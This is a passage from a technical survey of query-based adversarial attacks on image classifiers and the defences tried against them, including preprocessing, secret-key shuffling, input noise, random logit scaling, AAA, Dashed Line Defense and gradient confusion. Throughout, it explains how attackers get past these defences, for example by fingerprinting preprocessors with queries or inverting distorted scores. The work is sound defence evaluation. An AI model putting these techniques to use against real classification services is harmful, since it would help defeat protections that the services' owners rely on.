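The difference between the first and last columns is what the attacker gained from querying the target. The labels raised the success rate by about 25 points against k-WTA and ADP and by 12.5 against the vanilla network. They made almost no difference against BaRT-4, and the attacker did slightly worse with them against BUZz-8. Mahmood and colleagues explain that their attacker discarded every picture the defence refused, so refusals left it with less training data. They leave open whether an attacker could use the refusals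 instead, but one who knew how BUZz works probably could, since a refusal means that at least two of the models disagree about that picture.

The defenses that resisted attacks also lost accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 lowered it from 92.8% to 75.7%, and Odds lowered it by 21 points. On Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-8 lowered it by 16 points and BaRT with six transformations by 15. Using more transformations didn't reliably help. With ten, BaRT lost 44 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and resisted MIM less well than with four. A version of BUZz with two models offered a better trade-off, losing 8 points and holding MIM to a success rate of 24.8%.

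BUZz's result needs an independent test, because Mahmood, van Dijk and other colleagues had proposed BUZz themselves in 2019, and nobody in the study designed an attack specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues did test Odds this way, though only with a white-box attacker, and got past it and twelve other defences.

### What knowing the preprocessor is worth

Preprocessing can make a classifier look robust even when nobody intended it as a defence. SHIELD, a defence from 2018, compresses random blocks of each picture at different JPEG qualities and takes a vote among four networks. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* re-examined it and found that adversarial pictures failed against the public code but worked against another implementation with the same networks. The public code also cropped each picture, a step left over from training that the attacks hadn't allowed for,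 and much of SHIELD's reported robustness came from that crop.

Without the crop, SHIELD classified 63.3% of clean pictures correctly. A gradient attack by someone who knew only the networks' architecture lowered accuracy to 38.1%. Accuracy fell to 21.4% when the attacker also knew the defence's design and settings and had trained four similar networks, and to 1.7% when the attacker had all the real weights. Knowing the design lowered accuracy by about 17 more points, but none of these attackers queried the system.

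Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured what such knowledge is worth to query attackers who see only labels. The classifier was the same undefended ResNet-18 throughout, trained on ImageNet. They changed the preprocessor in front of it and whether the attack took the preprocessor into account. Each attack had 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures, and they tuned the settings of every attack, so the unaware attackers weren't handicapped by bad settings. The result is the average ℓ2 distance between the original picture and the adversarial example, with a smaller distance meaning a stronger attack. These are the figures for untargeted HopSkipJump:

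| Preprocessing | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, averaging (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural compression (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

In the worst resizing case, an attacker unaware of the preprocessor needed a change seven times as large as with no preprocessor. In tests with another attack, QEBA, the unaware attacker's change stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than the aware attacker's.

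For cropping and resizing, the aware attacker avoids the preprocessor altogether. The attacker shrinks the picture to the size that the classifier uses and runs an ordinary attack on the small version. Resizing is a linear operation, which a matrix $M$ can represent, so the attacker can then calculate the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the small adversarial one:

$$\delta = M^{+}\,(x'_{\text{small}} - x_{\text{small}}) .$$

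Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. When the resizing keeps one pixel from each block, this changes only the pixels that survive.

Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method, because the attacker can't search freely among pictures that are already rounded. The aware version of HopSkipJump applies the preprocessor to each displaced copy before querying it, and averages the displacements that remain:

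$$u'_b = \frac{t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x)}{\|t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x)\|} .$$

The average then contains only directions that change the classifier's input. The attacker uses a smooth approximation of the preprocessor to map the resulting gradient back to the original image.

An attacker aware of the preprocessor needed smaller changes to fool the classifier when inputs went through 4-bit rounding or JPEG compression than when there was no preprocessor. This may be because a change just large enough to cross a rounding threshold becomes a full step by the time it reaches the classifier. Compression may also have moved some pictures closer to the decision boundary before the attack began.

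Unaware attackers do worse partly because the change is measured in ℓ2. A picture 1,024 pixels wide is 4.6 times as wide as one of 224, so the same change to every pixel has an ℓ2 norm 4.6 times as large, which is also the ratio of 16.5 to 3.6. The unaware attacker apparently put nearly all of the perturbation on pixels that the resizing then discarded. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing those pixels doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so cropping and this kind of resizing should barely hinder the attacks in the earlier sections. Rounding and compression could still hinder them, especially attacks that use small test steps.

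Knowing how the input is transformed often helped more than using a better attack. With the resizing that keeps single pixels, the weakest attack that knew about the resizing, Sign-OPT, got down to a distance of 5.8, while the best attack that didn't know got down only to 16.5. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz also built a label-only attack that accounts for resizing, and found that most defences meant to protect the resizing step were ineffective against it.

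Sitawarin and colleagues say in their abstract that preprocessor-aware attacks are about as effective as attacks on the classifier alone, but their results support this only for simple preprocessors. Against the Hyperprior compressor, the aware attacker still needed a distance of 15.8. In targeted attacks with QEBA, knowing about this compressor reduced the distance only from 78.6 to 75.8. Chains of preprocessors were also hard to attack. With resizing, cropping and JPEG together, awareness reduced QEBA's distance from 283.1 to 153.7, compared with 19.1 for a classifier with no preprocessor.

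The gap probably remains because the aware query attacker failed to find nearby adversarial examples, not because neural compression removed them. As described earlier, Räber and colleagues found adversarial examples for almost every picture and left a classifier behind Hyperprior with almost no accuracy, though they used a different network and a different norm.

White-box retests of the older transformations give similar results. *DRIFT* (2025) used attacks that approximate the preprocessor's gradient and average over its random choices. With changes of up to 4/255, JPEG compression and BaRT kept almost no accuracy on any of four networks, including two transformers. DiffPure, which cleans images with an image-generating network, did moderately well, but its results depended heavily on its settings. The paper proposes a competing defence, so there was no incentive to weaken the attacks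 on these ones. Still, the near-zero accuracies can't be an artefact of too strong an attack, because every success is a real adversarial example.

#### Finding out which preprocessor is in use

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessor can often identify it with queries. In Sitawarin and colleagues' method, the attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different labels but differ by only one brightness step in one pixel. The pair is so close to the decision boundary that almost any visible change will give both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both pictures in ways that preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change.

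They tested this on ImageNet classifiers that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, with ten randomly chosen models in each experiment. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and a JPEG quality setting took 70. An arbitrary resizing operation took 632, but only about 49 if the attacker considered just the common sizes. The attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once and can then attack any number of pictures, so hiding an ordinary preprocessor gives the owner very little protection. The method relies on the preprocessor giving the same result every time and being on the attacker's list of guesses, so it wouldn't work unchanged on BaRT.

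### Does a secret key survive queries?

Key-based defences replace the short list of possible preprocessors with one far too long for an attacker to guess from. The standard version divides each picture into small square blocks and shuffles the colour values within each block in an order set by a secret key. A block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values to shuffle. The owner trains the classifier on shuffled pictures and shuffles every incoming picture in the same way. As in cryptography, the attacker may know the method but not the key.

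The key works well against an attacker who has to use a surrogate. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) adapted a vision transformer to shuffled pictures and attacked it with AutoAttack at 4/255. The gray-box attacker has the original transformer, the training data and a full description of the defence, and makes a surrogate by repeating the procedure with a guessed key. AutoAttack reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to zero. Against examples made on the surrogate, the keyed version with 4-by-4 blocks kept 81.45% accuracy, two points below its accuracy on clean pictures. Examples made on the original transformer, which need no guessed key, were slightly more effective and left it with 78.76%.

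This protection depends on how the owner trains the model. When MaungMaung and colleagues used LoRA to adjust only 1.57% of the parameters, accuracy against the guessed-key attacker fell to 51.56% with 4-by-4 blocks and 0.73% with 16-by-16 blocks. They suspect that training so few parameters doesn't fully capture the shuffling. If so, models with different keys probably stay similar enough for adversarial examples to transfer between them.

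None of these attackers queried the keyed model. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but Square Attack ran against the surrogate, so its feedback came only from a model with the wrong key. However, the threat model in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the source of MaungMaung and colleagues' shuffling method, does allow the attacker to query the protected model.

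A query attacker doesn't need the key, because the service applies it to every query. In the two-feature example, suppose the service secretly swaps the features and the classifier has learned the weights in the opposite order. The original input still returns a margin of 1.2, and the two test steps still return 1.4 and 1.1. The attacker learns how each feature affects the answer without knowing that the service swapped them. An attacker with a surrogate that doesn't swap the features, or swaps different ones, would get the directions wrong.

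AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested Square Attack on CIFAR-10 against classifiers that transform their inputs with a secret key. The attack could make changes of up to 8/255 and 2,000 queries. The key gave almost no protection, even though it stayed secret. The attack succeeded on 98.86% of pictures against a keyed classifier, compared with 99.19% against the undefended one. It succeeded on 98.80% against an older keyed defence that shuffles the whole picture, but on only 33.50% against an adversarially trained network.

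AprilPyone and Kiya's remedy is to have nine models with different keys vote. Users receive the label that most of the models predict, but the scores come from a single front-end model. When the front-end model used 16-by-16 blocks and the others used 2-by-2 blocks, Square Attack's success rate fell to 0.82%. Among three score-based attacks, the highest success rate was 8.90%, for SPSA, which estimates gradients. Clean accuracy was 95.56%, about the same as with no defence.

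Those rates are low largely because the scores come from the front-end model alone, while the label comes from a vote of all nine. An attacker can push the front-end model to a wrong answer while the other eight still outvote it, and the scores don't show how close the vote is. When all nine models used 2-by-2 blocks, so that the front-end model resembled the rest, SPSA's success rate rose to 58.33% and Square Attack's to 11.32%. A label-only attacker would get feedback from the vote and wouldn't be misled by the scores, but AprilPyone and Kiya didn't test a label-only attack.

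## Do they work when the classifier adds noise or alters its scores?

The nine-model vote resisted score-based attacks largely because its scores came from a model that did not decide the label. Other defences work only by making the scores less useful. The owner keeps the same classifier and either adds random noise to each query or changes the scores by a fixed rule before returning them. These defences need little or no retraining, and several roughly halve Square Attack's success rate in published tests. Attackers who know how the defence works often regain much of their lost success rate. A defence that never changes a label has no effect on attacks that ignore the scores.

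### Noise added to the input

A query attacker compares the answers to slightly different pictures, so a small random change to each answer can spoil the comparison. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a little noise in every input neutralised most query attacks and cost almost no accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea under the name Random Noise Defense (RND). The service draws fresh Gaussian noise $v$ for each query and classifies $x + \nu v$ instead of $x$, where $\nu$ sets the size of the noise. An attacker who tests a step of size $\mu$ in direction $u$ then measures this slope:

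$$\frac{L(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - L(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu} .$$

The two noise terms differ, so they don't cancel. In the two-feature example, suppose the service adds noise with $\nu = 0.1$ to both features. The noise typically moves the margin by about 0.22, while a test step of 0.1 moves it by 0.2 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The attacker will often get the direction wrong, but can make this error less often by taking a longer step or by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

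| Attacker's method | Chance of a wrong sign, first feature | Chance of a wrong sign, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.1, one query per point | 26% | 38% |
| Step of 0.1, average of ten queries per point | 2% | 16% |
| Step of 0.5, one query per point | Under 0.1% | 6% |

Averaging $n$ answers shrinks the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so where the margin is close to linear, an attacker can overcome the noise with fewer queries by taking a longer step. Qin and colleagues find that the defence's strength depends on $\nu/\mu$, the ratio of noise size to step size. When NES, the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues, took steps as large as the noise (both 0.01), it almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated how well small noise defends a classifier.

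Attackers can't lengthen their steps indefinitely, because a network's margin is curved. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The theorems by Qin and colleagues give only upper limits on the number of queries an attack needs, so they don't prove that noise forces attackers to make many more. Fu and colleagues object that a guarantee for the defender would have to be a lower limit.

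### Averaging repeated queries

Averaging over a defence's random choices is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Qin and colleagues tested it with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries per picture and noise of $\nu = 0.02$. When Square Attack averaged ten answers at each point, its success rate rose from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. Averaging slightly lowered NES's success rate on ImageNet, from 23.8% to 21.9%, because the budget then allowed only a tenth as many steps.

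NES did badly in that test mainly because its steps were only 0.001, a twentieth the size of the noise. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. Against the same level of noise, NES then succeeded on 75.5% of ImageNet pictures and Square Attack on 89.9%. The two tests may have used different networks, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points in NES's success rate. Evaluations with default step sizes can therefore make input noise look like a much stronger defense than it is.

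For a real network, averaging recovers the margin of a smoothed version of the classifier, not the original's. This makes little difference to the attacker, because the service will also add noise to the finished adversarial example.

### Noise inside the network and random scaling

The owner can also add noise later in the computation. Randomized Feature Defense adds it to the values that pass between the network's layers, and works well when the noise is added at the second-to-last layer. Boundary Defense adds it to the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities.

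Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose multiplying all the logits $z$ by a single random number, drawn afresh for each query:

$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b), \qquad 0 < a < b .$$

A positive multiplier $m$ can't change which logit is largest, so random logit scaling (RLS) never changes the label. But it can change the margin a lot. If there are only two classes, with logits 2 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.73 when $m = 1$, 0.62 when $m = 0.5$ and over 0.99 when $m = 5$.

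Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack against these defences with 10,000 queries and an ε of 0.05. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy lost (points) | ImageNet: success rate | ImageNet: clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 79.02% | 3.44 | 75.45% | 2.1 |
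| Feature noise | 70.94% | 0.64 | 77.52% | 0.2 |
| Logit noise | 66.19% | 0.44 | 87.78% | 2.2 |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 59.85% | 0 | 59.55% | 0 |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.05% | 0 | 48.52% | 0 |

With the widest range of multipliers, successful attacks on ImageNet took only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended network. Attacks tended to succeed almost immediately or not at all, probably because Square Attack stores the lowest margin it has measured. Suppose a picture with a true margin of 2 gets a multiplier of 0.5, so the attacker records a margin of 1. A better picture with a true margin of 1 will usually get a larger multiplier and show a larger margin, so the attacker discards it. Querying the current best picture again before each comparison would prevent one low multiplier from blocking the search, but it would take twice as many queries.

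To test an adaptive attacker, Dashtbani and colleagues combined Square Attack with averaging of the classifier's answers on CIFAR-10. They fixed the number of steps at 1,000, so an attacker who averaged ten answers per step used up to 10,000 queries. Averaging raised the attack's success rate from 57.01% to 74.17% against input noise with ν = 0.02, and from 58.90% to 71.59% against feature noise. Against the widest version of random scaling, the rate rose only from 36.34% to 42.53%.

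Much of that gain may come from the extra queries. In the earlier test on the same network, against the same input noise, Square Attack succeeded on 79.02% of pictures with 10,000 queries and no averaging, compared with 74.17% with averaging. Qin and colleagues, however, found that averaging helped a lot at a fixed query budget. Their Square Attack may have used smaller squares, which change the margin less and so benefit more from averaging.

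Averaging is also an inefficient way to attack random scaling. The same multiplier applies to every class, so an attacker can cancel it with a single query by taking a ratio of the gaps between logits. If the true logits are 4, 3 and 1, the service might return 40, 30 and 10, or 8, 6 and 2. In both cases, the gap between the first and second logits is a third of the gap between the first and third. Random scaling doesn't affect an attacker who lowers this ratio instead of the margin, and the ratio reaches zero exactly when the label is about to change.

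This attacker fits Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, in which the service returns scaled logits and the attacker knows the design but not $m$. If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker can compute the same ratio from their logarithms, unless rounding removes the small probabilities. The low success rates under averaging therefore don't show that random scaling resists an attack designed for it.

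### Scores that mislead on purpose

AAA, the defence described earlier, alters scores by a fixed rule instead of at random. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*). The simplest version, AAA-linear, reflects each margin about the midpoint of its interval, as in the earlier two-feature example. With the default τ = 6, the service reports a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 as $6 - L$, so 2 becomes 4 and 1 becomes 5. An attacker who minimises the reported margin therefore rejects a change that lowers the true margin from 2 to 1, while one who maximises it accepts the change.

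The jump between intervals also misleads an attacker who is trying to minimise the margin. The service reports a true margin of 6.1, which lies in the next interval, as 11.9, but it reports 5.9 as 0.1. The attacker therefore accepts a step from 6.1 to 5.9, after which every small step towards the decision boundary raises the reported margin again.

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at an ε of 8/255. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the network's accuracy was 0.09% without the defense and 80.59% with it. An adversarially trained network had 67.44% accuracy. With only 100 queries, reversing the direction of the attack lowered AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%.

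Chen and colleagues designed AAA-sine to counter the reversed attack by replacing the straight lines with a wave. With the default settings, the reported margin falls as the true margin drops from 6 to about 4.3, rises until the true margin reaches about 1.7, and then falls again. An attack that only minimises the reported margin gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and one that only maximises it gets stuck near 1.7, if it gets that far. In their test of a reversed attack with 100 queries, the classifier with AAA-sine kept 76.41% accuracy.

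An attack can get past the wave by alternating between the two directions, which Dashtbani and colleagues call the Pendulum attack. It is essentially the rule that Fu and colleagues added to Square Attack, with a change of direction after $k$ consecutive steps without improvement. From 4.3, maximising can lead either forward to 1.7 or back towards 6, so an attack may need to change direction several times. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 81.42% with $k = 10$. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, so a test limited to 100 queries had little chance of revealing the weakness.

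Switching direction helped less in tests with smaller query budgets. It added about 14 points to Square Attack's success rate in Javeri and colleagues' 1,000-query test and about 16 points in Fu and colleagues' 2,500-query test, compared with 36 points in the 10,000-query test. The networks also differed, so the budget may not be the only reason.

Attackers need only suspect a defence to try direction-switching. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that adaptive attacks are difficult in practice because attackers don't know which defence they face and would need extra queries and effort to find out. A wrong guess also weakens the attack only slightly. On an undefended network, the version by Fu and colleagues left 5.9% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack.

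### Dashed Line Defense

Direction-switching works against AAA because each stretch of the curve misleads only one kind of attacker. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead both at once by breaking the curve into many short pieces. Let $b = \tau\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor$ be the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin $L$, and let $r = L - b$ be the distance above it. The service reports

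$$L_{\text{reported}} = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r & \text{if } r/\tau \in S \\ b + h\tau - h\,r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The upper formula rises with the true margin, and the lower one falls. The set $S$ consists of narrow bands spread evenly over the interval, so the service switches between the formulas many times as the margin changes. With the settings in the main tests (τ = 6, $h$ = 0.3 and bands that cover half of the interval), each piece is 0.12 wide.

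| True margin | Formula | Calculation | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Upper | 1.8 + 0.7 × 2.0 | 3.20 |
| 1.9 | Lower | 1.8 − 0.3 × 1.9 | 1.23 |
| 1.7 | Upper | 1.8 + 0.7 × 1.7 | 2.99 |
| 1.6 | Lower | 1.8 − 0.3 × 1.6 | 1.32 |

An attacker who minimises the reported margin moves from a true margin of 2.0 to 1.9 and then gets stuck, because the service reports every smaller positive margin as more than 1.23. The attacker therefore rejects 1.7 and 1.6. An attacker who maximises the reported margin instead accepts 1.7, which is reported as 2.99, but from there higher reported values lie at higher true margins, further from the boundary.

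Fu and colleagues prove that this trap is very hard to escape by minimising alone, even with unlimited queries. Their theorem covers a version that picks between the formulas at random, using the upper one with probability $p$. If the true margin starts at τ or more and no step changes it by as much as $s$, the attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - s)/s \rfloor} .$$

For τ = 6, $s$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.5, the theorem's limit is 1 in 2,048. But in the experiments, the standard Square Attack succeeded on more than a quarter of pictures against one network. Many of those pictures probably started with a margin below 6, or Square Attack moved the margin further in one step than the theorem allows.

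The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an ε of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the standard attack, Fu and colleagues tried direction-switching and two tactics that sometimes accept a worse picture to escape local optima. "Explore" accepts a worse picture half the time. Simulated annealing does so often at first and less often later. The table gives a WideResNet-50's accuracy after the attacks.

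| Tactic | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Direction-switching | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Explore | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

AAA-linear looks best against the standard attack but falls from 73.4% to 22.2% when the attacker switches direction. Dashed Line Defense never falls below 60.9%. The input-noise column probably overstates how well that defense works, because none of the four tactics averages the answers to repeated queries.

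Annealing hurts Dashed Line Defense most, but it is a poor attack in general. On the undefended network it leaves 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack, so an attacker who wrongly suspects this defence and uses annealing does much worse than with the standard attack. Annealing is weak because of its settings. It accepts a rise of $\Delta$ in the reported margin with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step. The probability of accepting a rise of 1 is 96% at the start and still about 84% after 500 steps, so the scores barely influence the search for much of the attack.

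The 60.9% mainly measures how weak the search is, since it mostly ignores the scores and does about as well with unaltered scores (58.1%) as with distorted ones. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium in which attacker and defender both play their best strategies, but this holds only among the four tactics they tried.

An attacker who knows τ and $h$ could do much better, because the distortion is reversible. Within the lowest interval, the upper formula gives only values above 1.8 and the lower formula gives only values below 1.8. A reported margin of 3.20 must come from the upper formula, so the true margin is (3.20 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2.0. A reported margin of 1.23 must come from the lower formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 1.23)/0.3 = 1.9. The same calculation works in every interval, and the attacker doesn't need to know the bands in $S$. If the service returns exact scores,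 the attacker can undo the defence after each query and run the standard attack as if the network were undefended.

Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which formula applies, but they don't test an attacker who inverts the rule. Keeping τ and $h$ secret might help, but perhaps not much, because both formulas give $h\tau$ as the true margin approaches zero. An attacker can therefore read off that product from any picture close to the decision boundary. Attackers needed to know only the general idea of AAA, but the numerical settings also matter for this defence, so a gray-box attacker who knows only the design is weaker than one who also knows the settings.

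Fu and colleagues consider an informed attacker for the random version, and reject that version as a result. The attacker repeats a query until two different answers appear, and the larger one must come from the upper formula. They say this takes five queries on average when both formulas are equally likely, but a direct calculation gives three. Their recommended version always gives the same answer to the same picture, which prevents this attack.

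### Gradient confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change the margin without considering how the picture affects it. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that does take this into account. Their gradient confusion defence uses the network's own gradients to choose scores that lead the attacker in a wrong direction. If $f$ is the true difference between the top two probabilities and $\tilde f$ the difference the attacker sees, the service looks for scores that minimise

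$$\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \rangle ,$$

subject to a limit on how far the scores may move in total. The service also keeps the original top label. Finding these scores exactly is impractical, so it uses an approximation, which adds about 15% to the time per query.

A random search misjudges a step when the true and visible margins move in opposite directions. For small steps in random directions, this happens with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two margins' gradients. Javeri and colleagues measured angles from about 25° to 84° on ten ImageNet pictures, with many near 50°. At 50°, the attacker would misjudge about 28% of steps. At 90°, the attacker would misjudge half of them, and only above 90° would it misjudge more than half.

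In tests with 1,000 queries and an ε of 0.05, the defence lowered Square Attack's success rate on the ViT-B/16 transformer from 97.90% to 33.83%, though AAA-sine lowered it further, to 26.74%. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence lowered the rate from 99.38% to 30.71%, compared with 43.41% for AAA-sine and 47.31% for random scaling. The defence had no effect on clean accuracy.

On the ResNet-18, successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. Most of the other attacks apparently got stuck. The measured angles don't fully explain this, since an attacker who is right on most steps should still make progress. On the transformer, successful attacks took 257 queries on average, so a larger budget might raise the success rate there.

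Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks that they call adaptive, both on the transformer.

| Defence | Standard Square Attack | With averaging | With direction-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 26.74% | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Gradient confusion | 33.83% | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Both "adaptive" attacks did worse against gradient confusion than the standard one. This is expected for averaging, because the defence gives the same answer every time a query is repeated. An attacker who sends each query ten times learns nothing from the repeats and has only 100 different queries left. Javeri and colleagues note that averaging can't remove a fixed bias. Direction-switching exploits the waves in AAA's curve, which gradient confusion doesn't have. By the standard that Athalye and colleagues set, neither attack was adapted to this defence. The paper's worst-case comparison leaves out the standard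 attack, so it gives 30.12% for gradient confusion, although the highest measured rate was 33.83%.

An attack designed for gradient confusion could use the score ratios that the defence preserves. On ImageNet, the service alters only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time, then rescales all of them, so the other 980 keep their ratios to one another. Those ratios still depend on the picture as they would without the defence, and might help an attacker find a better direction. A gray-box attacker with a good surrogate could also run the defence on the surrogate to learn how its altered scores relate to the true ones. Until somebody tries attacks like these, 33.83% is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

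### Attackers who ignore the scores

Random scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion share a more basic weakness, which is that they keep the predicted label and so leave the decision boundary unchanged. A label-only attacker gets the same answers from the defended service as from the undefended one, and so succeeds equally often. An attacker who knows that a service alters its scores in this way can ignore the scores and use only the labels.

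The earlier figures for label-only attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 therefore also apply to a ResNet-50 with any of these four defences. With 1,000 queries and an ε of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 89.5% of pictures and DPAttack on 97.5%. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, succeeded on only 48.52% of pictures when random scaling protected the same architecture.

The designers of these defences accept the point. Fu and colleagues place label-only attacks outside the scope of their defence, which they say "neither helps nor harms" in that setting. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are less of a threat because they need thousands of queries instead of dozens. Chen and colleagues make the same argument and support it with a test of RamBoAttack, a label-only attack, on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy left after 2,500 queries at several ℓ2 budgets.

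| ℓ2 budget | RamBoAttack, no defence | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

RamBoAttack barely affects the network at the two smaller budgets, as predicted in the reply. But its results would be practically the same with AAA in place, so they should be compared with the last column. At a budget of 2.0, this label-only attack already does slightly more damage than Square Attack does to the defended network. At 2.5, it leaves 10.38% accuracy, compared with 63.46% for Square Attack. For scale, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.

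The reply is also less convincing now. It was reasonable in 2022, when good label-only attacks often needed thousands of queries, but DPAttack now succeeds on two thirds of pictures within 100 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 at an ε of 0.05. The reply still has some merit for smaller perturbation budgets and for targeted attacks, where searching with labels alone still takes many queries.

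### The cost of noise that changes labels

Noise in the input, the features or the logits does affect label-only attackers, because it can change the label of a picture near the decision boundary, where they search. In the two-feature example with ν = 0.1, an input whose true margin is 0.1 gets the wrong label about a third of the time. A binary search for the boundary then gets contradictory answers, so the attacker has to repeat queries. Zheng and colleagues found that noise of this kind makes attacks slower but only slightly less successful.

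Adding noise also makes the classifier less accurate for ordinary users, since some of their pictures are near the boundary too. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, input noise with ν = 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 96.60% to 93.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.90% to 73.00% on ImageNet. Fu and colleagues started with pictures that each network classified correctly, and the same noise without any attack caused errors on 2.5% to 4.3% of them. The loss of accuracy depends on the network. Dashtbani and colleagues measured a loss of 3.95 points on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.51 on another.

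Training on noisy images makes a network less sensitive to noise, so the owner can add more of it. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their networks this way and raised ν to 0.05. Square Attack's tuned success rate fell from 88.4% to 62.2% on CIFAR-10 but only from 89.9% to 85.4% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about one more point on CIFAR-10 and two more on ImageNet.

Defences that don't change the label can still make the scores less useful. A user who sees a confidence of 80% expects the label to be right about 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 percentage points without a defence and 4.0 to 4.5 with random scaling. AAA-sine reduced the gap to 2.2, because AAA also corrects the confidence as it alters the scores. On ImageNet, gradient confusion changed the scores by an average total of 0.58 out of a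 possible 2, about twice as much as AAA did.

An owner can combine altered scores with adversarial training, which, unlike AAA, moves the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, adding AAA-linear to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under Square Attack from 67.44% to 80.13% without lowering its clean accuracy of 87.02%. Adding input noise to adversarially trained networks, with ν = 0.05 and an ε of 0.05, lowered Square Attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.1% to 61.4% on ImageNet, but reduced clean accuracy by two to three and a half points. A label-only attacker can ignore AAA's altered scores but still has to attack the adversarially trained network.

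## Do they work when the classifier watches for suspicious queries?

Noise and altered scores make each answer less useful, but the attacker can still send as many queries as the budget allows. With a stateful defence, the service stores users' queries and refuses to answer or closes the account when a new query looks too much like earlier ones. This affects label-only attackers as well as score-based ones, because both send many similar pictures. These defences stopped most attacks in their designers' tests, but later attacks got past nearly all of the defences.

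### How the service recognises an attack

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that most of these defences share. The service turns each picture into a short fingerprint that should barely change when the picture changes slightly. It compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones, then stores the new one. If the new fingerprint is closer to a stored one than a set threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack.

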